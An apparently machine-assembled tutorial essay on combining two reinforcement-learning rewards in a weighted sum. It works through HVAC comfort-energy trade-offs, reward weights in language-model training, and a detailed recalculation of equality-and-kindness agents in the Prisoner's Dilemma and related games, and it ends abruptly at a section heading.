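# Combining two independent rewards in a weighted sum, and choosing the weights

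## Two rewards, one number: the basic ideas

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the system's designer writes the rule that produces it. Most learning algorithms accept only one reward per step, but many tasks have several goals. Designers usually give each goal its own reward, multiply each reward by a weight and add the results. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes combining several goals into a single score as a common way to build such agents. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for controlling the climate in buildings, notes that many widely used algorithms rely on a weighted sum. The designer has to choose whether to add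 the rewards at all and how much weight to give each.

### From rewards to a pair of values

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), for example, describes an agent that runs the heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) in a home with eight zones. At each step the agent receives one penalty for the power the equipment draws and another for discomfort, which is the total number of degrees by which the zones fall below 20°C or rise above 26°C. A zone at 18°C adds 2 to the discomfort, and a zone at 23°C adds nothing. Both rewards are penalties, so they are never above zero, and the agent does well by keeping them close to zero.

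Call the energy reward r1 and the comfort reward r2. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions: for every situation it gives an action, or a probability for each possible action. "Heat only while someone is at home" is a policy. The return is the sum of the rewards over time. Designers usually discount later rewards, which means that they multiply the reward one step ahead by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on:

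return = r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

Discounting keeps the sum finite when the task has no end and makes a reward now count for more than the same reward later. Suppose a cold house warms up over three hours, with energy rewards of −3, −3 and −1 and comfort rewards of −2, −1 and 0. With γ = 0.9, the energy return is −3 − 2.7 − 0.81 = −6.51 and the comfort return is −2 − 0.9 − 0 = −2.9.

One run does not settle how good a policy is, because the weather varies and the policy itself may involve chance. The value of a policy is therefore its expected return, the average over everything that might happen while the agent follows it. With two rewards there are two expected returns, so the value is a pair, (V1, V2). Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, set out these definitions and point to the difficulty they bring. Any two single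 numbers have an order. Two pairs may not, as four heating policies with invented values show:

| Policy | V1 (energy) | V2 (comfort) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat all day | −10 | −1 |
| Heat while someone is home | −5 | −3 |
| Heat on a fixed timer | −7 | −4 |
| Never heat | −1 | −12 |

Heating while someone is home is better than the fixed timer on both rewards, so it Pareto-dominates the timer. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on each reward and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, which here means all except the timer. Switching between any two of these three policies improves one reward and worsens the other, and the reward pairs alone do not determine which trade is worth making.

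### The weighted sum as a price

Linear scalarisation settles the matter by putting a price on each reward. It turns the pair into one number,

β·V1 + (1−β)·V2,

where β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the first reward and 1−β is the weight on the second. The best policy is then the one with the highest total. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this linear form as the one that research on several objectives commonly adopts. Roijers and colleagues require both weights to be positive; many others also allow β to be exactly 0 or 1, in which case one of the rewards drops out.

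In the heating example, heating while someone is home has the highest total, −4, when β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, which puts most of the weight on comfort, heating all day is best, with a total of −1.9. At β = 0.9, never heating is best, with a total of −2.1. The best policy changes only at particular values of β, called breakpoints.

The timer does not have the highest total for any β between 0 and 1. Heating while someone is home scores higher on both rewards, so with positive weights its total must also be higher. For the same reason, no dominated policy can have the highest total. It does not follow that every policy on the Pareto front has the highest total for some β.

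A weight measures how much one unit of value adds to the total. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with a mine that yields several minerals. If V1 and V2 are the expected kilos of two minerals, the natural weights are their prices per kilo, and the weighted sum is the expected revenue from selling them. The heating weights work in the same way, but there are no market prices to use. With β = 0.6, the agent should accept one more unit of discomfort whenever doing so saves more than 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, of a unit of energy. The weight therefore has meaning only together with the units of the two rewards. Switching from degrees Celsius to degrees Fahrenheit without changing β would nearly double the penalty for the same discomfort. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) gives each term a scaling factor in addition to its weight, to keep the two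 terms at comparable sizes.

### Only the ratio of the weights matters

Designers often write down weights that do not add up to 1. Take any two positive weights, w1 and w2, and set β = w1/(w1 + w2). Then 1−β = w2/(w1 + w2), and

w1·V1 + w2·V2 = (w1 + w2)·[β·V1 + (1−β)·V2].

The factor w1 + w2 is positive and the same for every policy, so rescaling the totals by it does not change how the policies rank. Weights of 3 and 1, 30 and 10, or 0.75 and 0.25 all lead to the same best policy. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of the field, accordingly treats the ratio of the energy weight to the comfort weight as the quantity that selects a point on the trade-off.

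The conversion makes rewards written in different forms comparable. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the heating agent's reward is minus the energy used minus w times the discomfort, and the experiments test twelve values of w from 0.02 to 2. The energy weight is 1, so β = 1/(1 + w), which ranges from about 0.98 down to one third. The twelve values are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so they are unevenly spaced in β, with six of them at or below w = 0.2, where β is above 0.83.

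### Adding at every step gives the same total

The formula β·V1 + (1−β)·V2 concerns values, which are averages over whole runs. An agent in training has no access to those. It receives rewards one step at a time. What makes linear scalarisation so convenient is that the designer can do the adding at each step, by paying the agent the combined reward β·r1 + (1−β)·r2, and the expected return comes out the same. Writing E for the expected value and Σ for the sum over all steps k:

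E[Σ γᵏ·(β·r1(k) + (1−β)·r2(k))]

= β·E[Σ γᵏ·r1(k)] + (1−β)·E[Σ γᵏ·r2(k)]

= β·V1 + (1−β)·V2.

To get the first equality, multiply out the bracket, group the terms by reward, and use the fact that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The second equality is the definition of V1 and V2. We can check the result on the three cold hours from earlier. With β = 0.6, the combined rewards are −2.6, −2.2 and −0.6, and their discounted sum is −2.6 − 1.98 − 0.486 = −5.066. Weighting the two returns instead gives 0.6·(−6.51) + 0.4·(−2.9), which is also −5.066.

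The derivation holds whether or not the two rewards are independent, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when one reward always rises as the other falls. It does require the weights to stay fixed over time and both rewards to have the same discount factor. If energy had γ = 0.9 and comfort had γ = 0.99, the weights in the combined reward would have to change at every step.

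An algorithm built for one reward therefore needs no alteration. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the attractions of the linear form, since the designer can combine the rewards beforehand and run standard software. Single-reward theory also applies. Roijers and colleagues point out that, with a finite number of states and actions, at least one best policy for the combined reward always takes the same action in a given state, so it needs neither memory nor random choice. Other ways of combining two values can lack this convenience. For example, a designer who cares about the lower of the two values cannot simply give the agent the lower of the two rewards at each step, because the sum of the minimums is generally not the minimum of the sums.

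But combining the rewards into one number loses some information. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase. An agent with a single score can report only that swerving would have lowered its value by, say, 3.451. An agent with separate values could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by half a percentage point. Its owner could then judge whether the agent's estimate or its priorities were wrong.

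### Where such sums occur

Many current examples come from training language models. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used two rewards to train a model to reason, one for a correct answer and one for placing its reasoning between designated markers. The two had the same weight, so β = 0.5. A later version added a third reward for staying in one language, because the model's reasoning had mixed English and Chinese. This slightly lowered performance, but the developers kept it because people found the result more readable. Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, trained models on multiple-choice questions about videos with the answer reward plus 0.2 times a format reward. Dividing both weights by their sum, 1.2, gives β = 5/6 for the answer reward. Weights for three or more rewards can be divided by their sum in the same way. Onyame,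 Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *CURE-MED*, trained a medical model on a weighted sum of three rewards, for medical accuracy, answering in the language of the question, and format.

The rescaling argument can fail when training also subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, as it often does. The reference is usually an earlier version of the model itself. Multiplying both rewards by ten would then make the penalty ten times weaker relative to the rewards, and the best policy could change. The method behind *DeepSeek-R1* avoids this problem because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation within each group of sampled answers before applying the penalty, so a common factor cancels. Its formula uses β for the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the weight on the first reward.

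Researchers also use such sums to give an agent moral or social aims alongside its task. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small language model to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. In one version, the model's reward was its points minus a fixed penalty, ξ (xi), whenever it defected against an opponent who had cooperated the round before. If the moral reward is −1 for each such defection, the weights are 1 and ξ, and β = 1/(1 + ξ). Choosing the size of the penalty therefore sets the weight, even though the formula shows no β. In another version, the reward was the model's points plus its opponent's, which amounts to β = 0.5.

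Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, write the second kind of sum in its general form, with a weight α on the agent's own reward and 1−α on the rewards of others. Social psychologists call this balance social value orientation. An agent is entirely selfish at α = 1 and entirely selfless at α = 0. In a single round with the payoffs above, a player who maximises this sum does better by cooperating if α is below 3/4, whatever the opponent does, and by defecting if α is above 3/4.

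Most of these designs add their rewards with little argument for doing so, but Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) give a reason in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They weight a reward for equality by β and a reward for kindness by 1−β, and they chose a linear combination on the grounds that the two rewards are independent.

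## A worked case: an agent rewarded for equality and for kindness

The study in which Tennant and colleagues appeal to independence is simple enough to check by hand. Their agents choose between two moves, and each of the two rewards takes only two values in any one game, so a few lines of arithmetic give the best move for every β. The researchers also trained agents at six values of β, and we can compare those results with the arithmetic.

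The researchers studied how agents with different moral rewards behave towards one another. The utilitarian agent's reward is the joint payoff, while the deontological (duty-following) agent receives a penalty for defecting against a cooperator. The later language-model experiments reused both of these rewards. Two more agents are each rewarded for a single virtue, one for equality and the other for kindness. Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, usually credits a good person with several virtues, so the researchers also built a "virtue-mixed" agent that is rewarded for both. The last agent is selfish and receives only its own payoff.

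### Two virtues as formulas

The equality reward compares what the two players earned in the round just played:

equality = 1 − |own payoff − other's payoff| / (own payoff + other's payoff)

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, whichever player is ahead. Equal payoffs give a reward of 1, so two players with 1 point each earn the same equality reward as two players with 5 points each. If one player earns 4 and the other earns 1, the difference is 3, the sum is 5, and the reward is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The formula is a two-player variation on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.

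The kindness reward depends only on the agent's own move. The agent receives a fixed amount ξ for cooperating and nothing for defecting, whoever the opponent is and whatever the opponent does. For the agent with kindness as its only virtue, the researchers set ξ = 5, about as large as the highest payoff in their games. For the mixed agent they scaled the kindness reward to lie between 0 and 1, to match the range of the equality reward. With the scaled reward equal to 1 for cooperating, the mixed agent receives

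β·equality + (1−β) if it cooperates,

β·equality if it defects.

Scaling the kindness reward would make no difference to an agent rewarded only for kindness, but in the mixture an unscaled kindness reward would count five times as much at the same β. The scaling matches the two rewards only approximately, because the equality reward never falls below 0.4 in these games.

The mixed reward has no separate term for the agent's own payoff. Payoffs enter only through the equality term, which penalizes being ahead and being behind equally. If a mixed agent stops cooperating with an opponent who takes advantage of it, it does so to close the gap between their payoffs, and any improvement in its own payoff is a by-product.

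Tennant and colleagues say they add the two rewards because the rewards are independent. They mean that the equality reward can take either of its two values, whatever the value of the kindness reward.

### The four outcomes of a round

In the study's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 2 each. A lone defector earns 4 and leaves the cooperator with 1. (The later language-model experiments used slightly different payoffs.) A round can end in four ways:

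| Own move, other's move | Payoffs (own, other) | Equality | Kindness | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1, 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6β |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4β |
| Defect, defect | 2, 2 | 1 | 0 | β |

The independence claim is true in the sense that its authors give it. Equality can be 1 or 0.4 when kindness is 1, and it can be 1 or 0.4 when kindness is 0. (Whether this is a reason to add the two rewards is a separate matter.)

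The opponent's move rules out two of the four rows, so the agent chooses between the other two. Against a cooperator, the agent can cooperate and earn 1 on both rewards, or defect and earn 0.4 for equality and nothing for kindness. Both rewards favour cooperating, so β doesn't affect the choice. Against a defector, cooperating earns 1 for kindness but only 0.4 for equality, while defecting earns 1 for equality and nothing for kindness. The rewards now favour different moves, so the better one depends on β.

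### The experiment

Tennant and colleagues used two further games besides the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, also known as Chicken, somebody has to make a sacrifice or everyone suffers. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either may settle for a hare alone for fear that the other will not turn up. The payoffs, with the agent's own first, are:

| Own move, other's move | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
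|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1, 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 1 | 5, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Defect, defect | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The reason to defect differs between the games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a player gains from defecting only if the other player cooperates, a motive the authors call greed. In the Stag Hunt, a player gains from defecting only if the other player also defects, a motive they call fear. The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both.

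All the agents learned by tabular Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table with one entry, called a Q-value, for each combination of a situation and an action. The Q-value is the agent's current estimate of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes that action now and the actions it currently rates best afterwards. A situation is the pair of moves that the two players made in the previous round. There are four such pairs and two possible actions, so the table has eight entries. After each round, the agent makes a fresh estimate for the entry it has just used by adding the reward it received to the discounted value of the highest Q-value for the new situation. It then moves the old entry one hundredth of the way towards the fresh estimate.

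An agent that always took the action that looked best might never discover that another was better. The agents therefore acted at random some of the time. The share of random actions, called the exploration rate, started at 100% and fell steadily to zero.

Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 runs. They paired each of the six kinds of agent with every kind, including its own, which makes 21 pairings in each of the three games. They also tested the agents against opponents that do not learn, such as one that always defects and one that plays Tit for Tat, copying the other player's previous move. To judge the outcome for the pair, they totaled each of three quantities over the run: the two players' combined payoff, the equality reward, and the lower of the two payoffs.

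In the main experiments, the mixed agent had β = 0.5. It behaved indistinguishably from the agent rewarded only for kindness. It kept cooperating with a selfish opponent, which exploited it. In an appendix, Tennant and colleagues tested β = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The agent defended itself against exploitation only when β was above 0.8. The only tested value above 0.8 was 1, at which the agent is rewarded for equality alone.

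How bad exploitation looks depends on which of the three outcome measures is used. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator and a defector earn 5 points between them, more than the 4 that two defectors earn, but the equality reward is 0.4 instead of 1 and the lower payoff is 1 instead of 2. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, only the equality reward is worse under exploitation. The exploited pair earns 7 points, against 2 for a pair of defectors, and even the exploited player gets 2 points instead of 1. A mixed agent that defects against a defector in this game makes both players poorer to make them equal, an effect philosophers call levelling down. "Defensive" fairly describes defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it doubles the agent's own payoff, but it fits the Volunteer's Dilemma less well.

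### Where the best move changes

The four-row table can be used to calculate the weight at which a mixed agent should start defecting. The thresholds below are new calculations from the published payoffs and reward formulas, not results from the paper.

Cooperating always gains the agent 1−β in kindness. Against a cooperator it also gains 0.6β in equality, since it raises the equality reward from 0.4 to 1. Against a defector it loses 0.6β. The advantage of cooperating over defecting is therefore

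against a cooperator: (1−β) + 0.6β = 1 − 0.4β,

against a defector: (1−β) − 0.6β = 1 − 1.6β.

Against a cooperator, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is positive for every β from 0 to 1. Against an opponent who always defects, the advantage falls to zero at β = 1/1.6 = 0.625. Below that weight, the agent does better by cooperating, even though the opponent exploits it. Above that weight, it does better by defecting.

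The Stag Hunt has the same threshold, because the payoffs in its unequal outcomes are also 4 and 1. In the Volunteer's Dilemma these payoffs are 5 and 2, a smaller gap relative to their sum, so the equality reward falls only to 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. The agent gives up less equality by cooperating with a defector, so the threshold is higher, at β = 1/(1 + 3/7) = 0.7.

These numbers made the main result almost inevitable. At β = 0.5, a mixed agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma receives a reward of 0.7 per round when it cooperates with a defector and 0.5 when it defects, so it is rewarded more for being exploited than for defecting. More generally, at any β below 0.625, the worst reward for cooperating (1 − 0.6β) is higher than the best reward for defecting (β), so the agent should cooperate whatever it expects the other player to do in that round. The only exception would be against an opponent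 who responded to defection by cooperating more later.

The weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in the sweep all lie below the threshold in all three games. At each of them, a perfectly trained agent would behave as if it were rewarded for kindness alone. Of the six weights tested, only 0.8 could have produced different behaviour while still putting some weight on kindness. An experimenter who saw no change between 0 and 0.6 might conclude that the agent was insensitive to its weights, but the change happens all at once, at a point between the weights tested.

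### The threshold depends on the opponent

Few opponents defect every time. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p in each round, regardless of what the agent does. The agent's move then has no effect on later rounds, and it is enough to compare the average rewards for one round. Cooperating still gains 1−β in kindness. In equality it gains 0.6β with probability p and loses 0.6β with probability 1−p, an average change of 0.6β·(2p − 1). The advantage of cooperating is

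(1−β) + 0.6β·(2p − 1) = 1 − β·(1.6 − 1.2p),

so the agent should switch to defecting at

β = 1/(1.6 − 1.2p).

The same steps for the Volunteer's Dilemma give β = 7/(10 − 6p).

| Chance that the opponent cooperates (p) | Threshold, Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt | Threshold, Volunteer's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
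| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

An agent with any weight on kindness should cooperate with an opponent who cooperates at least half the time. The effect of a given β therefore depends on how often the opponent cooperates. At β = 0.7, an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma should defect against an opponent who never cooperates, but cooperate with one who cooperates a quarter of the time.

The calculation changes again when the opponent responds to the agent's moves. Suppose the agent is playing against Tit for Tat and has just defected, so its opponent is about to defect. If the agent cooperates now, it earns 1 − 0.6β this round and the full reward of 1 in every later round, because Tit for Tat will copy its cooperation. If it keeps defecting, it earns β in every round. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the discounted totals are 10 − 0.6β for cooperating and 10β for defecting, which are equal at β = 10/10.6,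 or about 0.94. An agent with β = 0.8 should therefore cooperate with Tit for Tat, even though it should defect against a constant defector.

Two mixed agents that meet each other at β = 0.8 face a choice much like the Stag Hunt. Each gets 1 per round if both cooperate and 0.8 if both defect. Both outcomes are stable, because an agent that switched alone would get only 0.32 by defecting or 0.52 by cooperating. Which outcome the pair reaches depends on how each expects the other to play. Mutual cooperation is easier to reach, because cooperating is the better move once the other agent cooperates more than about 29% of the time.

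The selfish opponent also learns, and what it learns depends on the game. Once its partner cooperates reliably, it earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In both games it therefore has good reason to become the constant defector assumed in calculating the thresholds of 0.625 and 0.7. In the Stag Hunt, a selfish player with a kind, reliably cooperative partner earns 5 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so it has no reason to defect.

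### The missing defection at β = 0.8

The calculated rewards and the experimental results don't match at one point, β = 0.8 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a constant defector, a mixed agent earns 0.52 per round for cooperating and 0.8 for defecting, so it should clearly defect. Yet Tennant and colleagues report defensive play only above β = 0.8. Two features of the training might explain the difference, though nobody appears to have tested either explanation.

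The opponents explored by making random moves, half of which were cooperative. Even after learning to defect, a selfish opponent with an exploration rate of 50% therefore cooperates a quarter of the time. For β = 0.8, defecting is the better move for the mixed agent only when the opponent cooperates less than about 29% of the time, which corresponds to an exploration rate below 58%. If the rate fell evenly over the 10,000 iterations, it reached 58% after roughly 4,200 of them. Until then, the mixed agent did better by cooperating, even with an opponent that defected whenever it wasn't exploring. The selfish opponent also needed some of that period to learn to defect, so averaged over the whole run it would cooperate at least a quarter of the time. At exactly a quarter, the advantage of defecting shrinks from 0.28 to 0.04 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperating is slightly better in the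 Volunteer's Dilemma.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the exploration rate ended at zero. By the last few thousand iterations the opponent was defecting almost every time, and a fully trained agent would have responded. The agents may have learned too slowly to do so. Each update closes only a hundredth of the gap between an old estimate and a new one, so an entry in the table needs about 300 updates to remove 95% of an error, and more if the target is still changing. An agent that spent the first 4,000 iterations learning that cooperation is rewarding would have to unlearn it, and would have fewer chances to do so as its exploration rate fell, because it would rarely try the move it ranked second.

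The pure equality agent needed 50,000 iterations, five times the length of a standard run, which is independent evidence that learning is slow at the equality end of the scale. The reward formula suggests why. While the opponent plays at random, cooperating and defecting both earn an average equality reward of 0.7, so the agent has no reason to prefer either move in the early rounds, when it explores most.

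Running a mixed agent with β = 0.8 against the opponent that always defects would help separate the two explanations. That opponent never explores, so if the agent still cooperated after 10,000 iterations, slow learning would be the more likely cause. Running 50,000 iterations against the selfish learner would be a second check. An unscaled kindness reward of 5 would also keep the agent cooperating at β = 0.8, because it would move the threshold to 5/5.6, or about 0.89. But the paper specifies the scaled reward for the mixed agent.

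The threshold of 0.625 describes the best policy for the reward, while the sweep records what agents learned in a limited time from opponents who were still learning. A designer who relied on the sweep alone might choose a β of 0.8, believing it produces a kind agent, and then find that the agent turned defensive with longer training.

### What the researchers did next

*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, the next study by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), moved from pairs to populations of 16 agents, which chose their partners before each game. It included the equality and kindness agents and their opposites, which seek inequality or aggression. It left out the mixed agent, so there was no β to vary. It also replaced the table of Q-values with a neural network and changed the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma to the ones the researchers later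 used with a language model.

The new payoffs would have substantially changed a mixed agent's incentives. A lone defector now earns 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0, so the equality reward is 1 − 4/4 = 0, where it used to be 0.4. Cooperating with a defector therefore reduces the agent's weighted equality reward by β, and the threshold against a constant defector falls from 0.625 to 0.5. This too is a new calculation. With equal weights, the 2023 agent was indistinguishable from a purely kind one, but under the new payoffs it would have been indifferent between cooperating and defecting, even though the reward formulas and β had not changed.

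The 2024 results do show how each virtue behaves alone. In populations where half the agents had the kindness reward, about 70% of players were cooperating by the end, though even the kindness agents went through a period of increasing defection first. Populations with a majority of equality agents cooperated less than those with a majority of any other well-meaning type. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the fact that mutual defection is as equal as mutual cooperation, as the four-row table shows. The equality agents reached the two outcomes about equally often and never learned to cooperate fully. Yet a majority of them kept selfish agents cooperating for longer than any other majority did, at a rate near 40%, about the same as the equality agents' own. An agent that cooperates with everyone gives a selfish partner no such reason to cooperate.

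The paper also reports that smaller values of ξ did not change the overall results. This is expected when each agent has a single reward, but it doesn't show that the same would hold for a mixture, where the size of ξ acts as a weight. The paper includes combining moral and self-interested motives in its plans for future work.

Their 2025 language-model experiments took up that plan, but with a moral penalty of fixed size, so they did not vary the balance between the two motives either. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) argues for combining moral rewards that designers write down in advance with reward models, which are programs trained on people's preferences to score a model's outputs. It describes written rewards as transparent but inflexible, and learned rewards as adaptable to particular users but hard to inspect. Any weighted sum of the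 two would need its own β, and the range of a learned score is much harder to determine than that of a formula with two values.

Other researchers built on the framework in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), which compares two ways of training a language model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One adds to the game payoff 0.5 times a moral reward for the model's actions. The other adds 0.5 times a score from 0 to 4, which a second language model gives for the quality of the moral reasoning. Both give the game payoff a weight of 1 and the added reward a weight of 0.5, or two thirds and one third when scaled to sum to 1. With the reasoning score, a model can gain up to 2 points a round from its explanation, twice what it would gain by defecting against a cooperator in the 2023 version of the game.

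## What independence does and does not justify

Tennant and colleagues add the equality and kindness rewards because the two are independent. "Independent" can describe which outcomes are possible, how often they occur together, or a person's preferences. The argument for a weighted sum depends on the third meaning.

### Three conditions that share a name

Two rewards have a product range if every value of one can occur with every value of the other. A list of the possible outcomes is enough to check this. Equality and kindness meet this condition in all three of the study's games, and Tennant and colleagues call them independent in this sense.

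Two rewards are uncorrelated if they show no linear association over the sampled behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this depends on the opponent, even though the game's grid of possible reward pairs stays the same. Against a constant cooperator the two rewards rise and fall together, and against a constant defector one rises as the other falls. Suppose the agent cooperates half the time and the opponent cooperates with probability p, neither responding to the other. The correlation is then the chance that the rewards match minus the chance that they differ, which is p − (1−p) = 2p − 1. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero only if the opponent cooperates half the time.

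Rewards can also be uncorrelated without having a product range, in which every value of one reward can occur with every value of the other. If the pairs (0, 0), (½, 1) and (1, 0) are equally likely, the correlation is zero, but (0, 1) never occurs, and the first reward is always ½ when the second is 1.

Additive independence is a condition on someone's preferences between gambles, which give each outcome a stated probability. Here that person is the designer or whoever's values the reward is meant to express. The condition holds if only the separate probabilities of each reward's levels matter to them, not how the levels are paired. Testing whether it holds requires asking them which gambles they prefer, because neither a list of possible outcomes nor a record of past behaviour can settle it.

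### What a product range provides

A product range has some value for the designer because it guarantees that neither reward is redundant. If kindness were high exactly when equality was high, the two rewards would always favour the same behaviour, and choosing between them would be pointless.

Independence also means that every combination of equality and kindness can occur, so we can compare them all without imagining any outcomes. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, give an example where most combinations don't exist. Three cars on sale have two engine sizes, three brands and three prices between them, which makes 18 combinations. The standard theory requires the buyer to have preferences over all 18. Abdellaoui and Gonzales treat this as an assumption about the set of outcomes. They state separately, as an axiom about preferences, that the buyer's ranking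 on one attribute does not depend on the level of another.

The best argument from a product range applies when each reward has only two levels. Call the levels 0 and 1, and suppose the designer always prefers more of either reward. Then (1, 1) is the best pair and (0, 0) the worst, and the only open question is how (1, 0) compares with (0, 1). If the designer prefers (1, 0), any β above one half gives the right ranking. If the designer prefers (0, 1), any β below one half does, and if the two are equally good, β is one half. Every such ranking of the four outcomes therefore fits some weighted sum. (In the study's own units, with equality running from 0.4 to 1, the tie falls at β = 0.625, the threshold against a constant defector.)

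This argument assumes that more of each reward is always better, which a product range does not guarantee. *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970) describes someone choosing dinners for tonight and tomorrow. This person prefers steak tonight if tomorrow's dinner is chicken, and chicken tonight if tomorrow's dinner is steak. All four menus are possible, but adding a fixed score for tonight's dinner to a fixed score for tomorrow's cannot reproduce these preferences.

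The argument also covers only outcomes that are certain. A learning agent maximises expected return, so it compares gambles. A reward that ranks the four outcomes correctly can still misrank gambles over them.

### The interaction term

Economists represent preferences over gambles with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected number. In *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, Keeney (1971) derived the form of this function under an assumption called utility independence. One reward is utility independent of another if preferences over gambles on the first don't depend on the level at which the second is fixed. If this holds in both directions, the rewards are mutually utility independent.

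Call the rewards x and y, pick a base level of each, x₀ and y₀, and set u(x₀, y₀) = 0. Two utility functions agree about all gambles only if one is a stretched and shifted copy of the other. So if the level of y does not affect preferences over gambles on x,

u(x, y) = f(y)·u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y),

where f(y) is the amount of stretching and is positive. The same reasoning with the rewards exchanged gives

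u(x, y) = h(x)·u(x₀, y) + u(x, y₀).

Setting the two right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

(f(y) − 1)/u(x₀, y) = (h(x) − 1)/u(x, y₀).

The left side depends only on y and the right side only on x, so both must equal some constant, k. Hence h(x) = 1 + k·u(x, y₀), and substituting this into the second equation gives Keeney's result:

u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y) + k·u(x, y₀)·u(x₀, y).

The formula is easier to read when everything runs from 0 to 1. Let u1 and u2 be the utilities of the separate rewards, each 0 at its worst level and 1 at its best. Let k1 be the utility of the best level of the first reward with the worst level of the second, and k2 the utility of the reverse. The best pair must have utility 1, which fixes the last coefficient:

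u = k1·u1 + k2·u2 + (1 − k1 − k2)·u1·u2.

The product at the end is the interaction term. It is zero when k1 = β and k2 = 1−β, which leaves a weighted sum. If k1 and k2 add up to less than 1, the interaction is positive and each reward is worth more when the other is present. If they add up to more than 1, each reward partly substitutes for the other.

In the equality and kindness case, the formula assumes very little. Each reward has two levels, so u1 and u2 can only be 0 or 1, and the formula just lists the utilities of the four outcomes, which are 0, k1, k2 and 1. The designer has to choose both k1 and k2. Using β leaves only one free choice, because it forces k1 and k2 to add up to 1. The study's main setting, β = 0.5, is equivalent to k1 = 0.375 for equality and k2 = 0.625 for kindness once equality is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

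### The coin-flip test

A person's choice between two gambles shows whether their interaction term is zero. The first gamble is a coin flip between (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the second is a coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each reward has an even chance of being high in both gambles, so only the pairing differs. The first has an expected utility of 1/2 and the second (k1 + k2)/2. The difference is half the coefficient of the interaction term, so the coefficient is zero for somebody who finds the gambles equally good and positive for somebody who prefers the first.

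In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that picks its moves by coin flip faces the first gamble against a constant cooperator, since half the rounds end in mutual cooperation and half in the agent exploiting its partner. Against a constant defector, it faces the second. With the study's rewards, both gambles average 0.5 + 0.2β per round, so for any β the agent earns the same average reward whether it exploits a cooperator half the time or is exploited half the time. A weighted sum of equality and kindness therefore doesn't suit a designer who thinks one of these is worse than the other.

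Fishburn doubted that people would pass this test in every setting. One of his gambles gives an even chance of earning $5,000 in each of two years or $100,000 in each. The other gives an even chance of earning $5,000 and then $100,000, or the reverse. Fishburn suspected that many people would prefer the second because it guarantees one good year. He thought indifference more reasonable when the attributes differ in kind. By that standard, energy use and comfort in a heated house are better candidates for a weighted sum than two years of income. It is less clear whether equality and kindness are good candidates, because they are different virtues but the same two moves determine both.

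The gambles have the same expected value on each reward, so the pair (V1, V2) cannot distinguish them. Judging policies by those two values alone therefore assumes additive independence. Harsanyi's theorem uses a closely related premise.

### Kindness that counts only between equals

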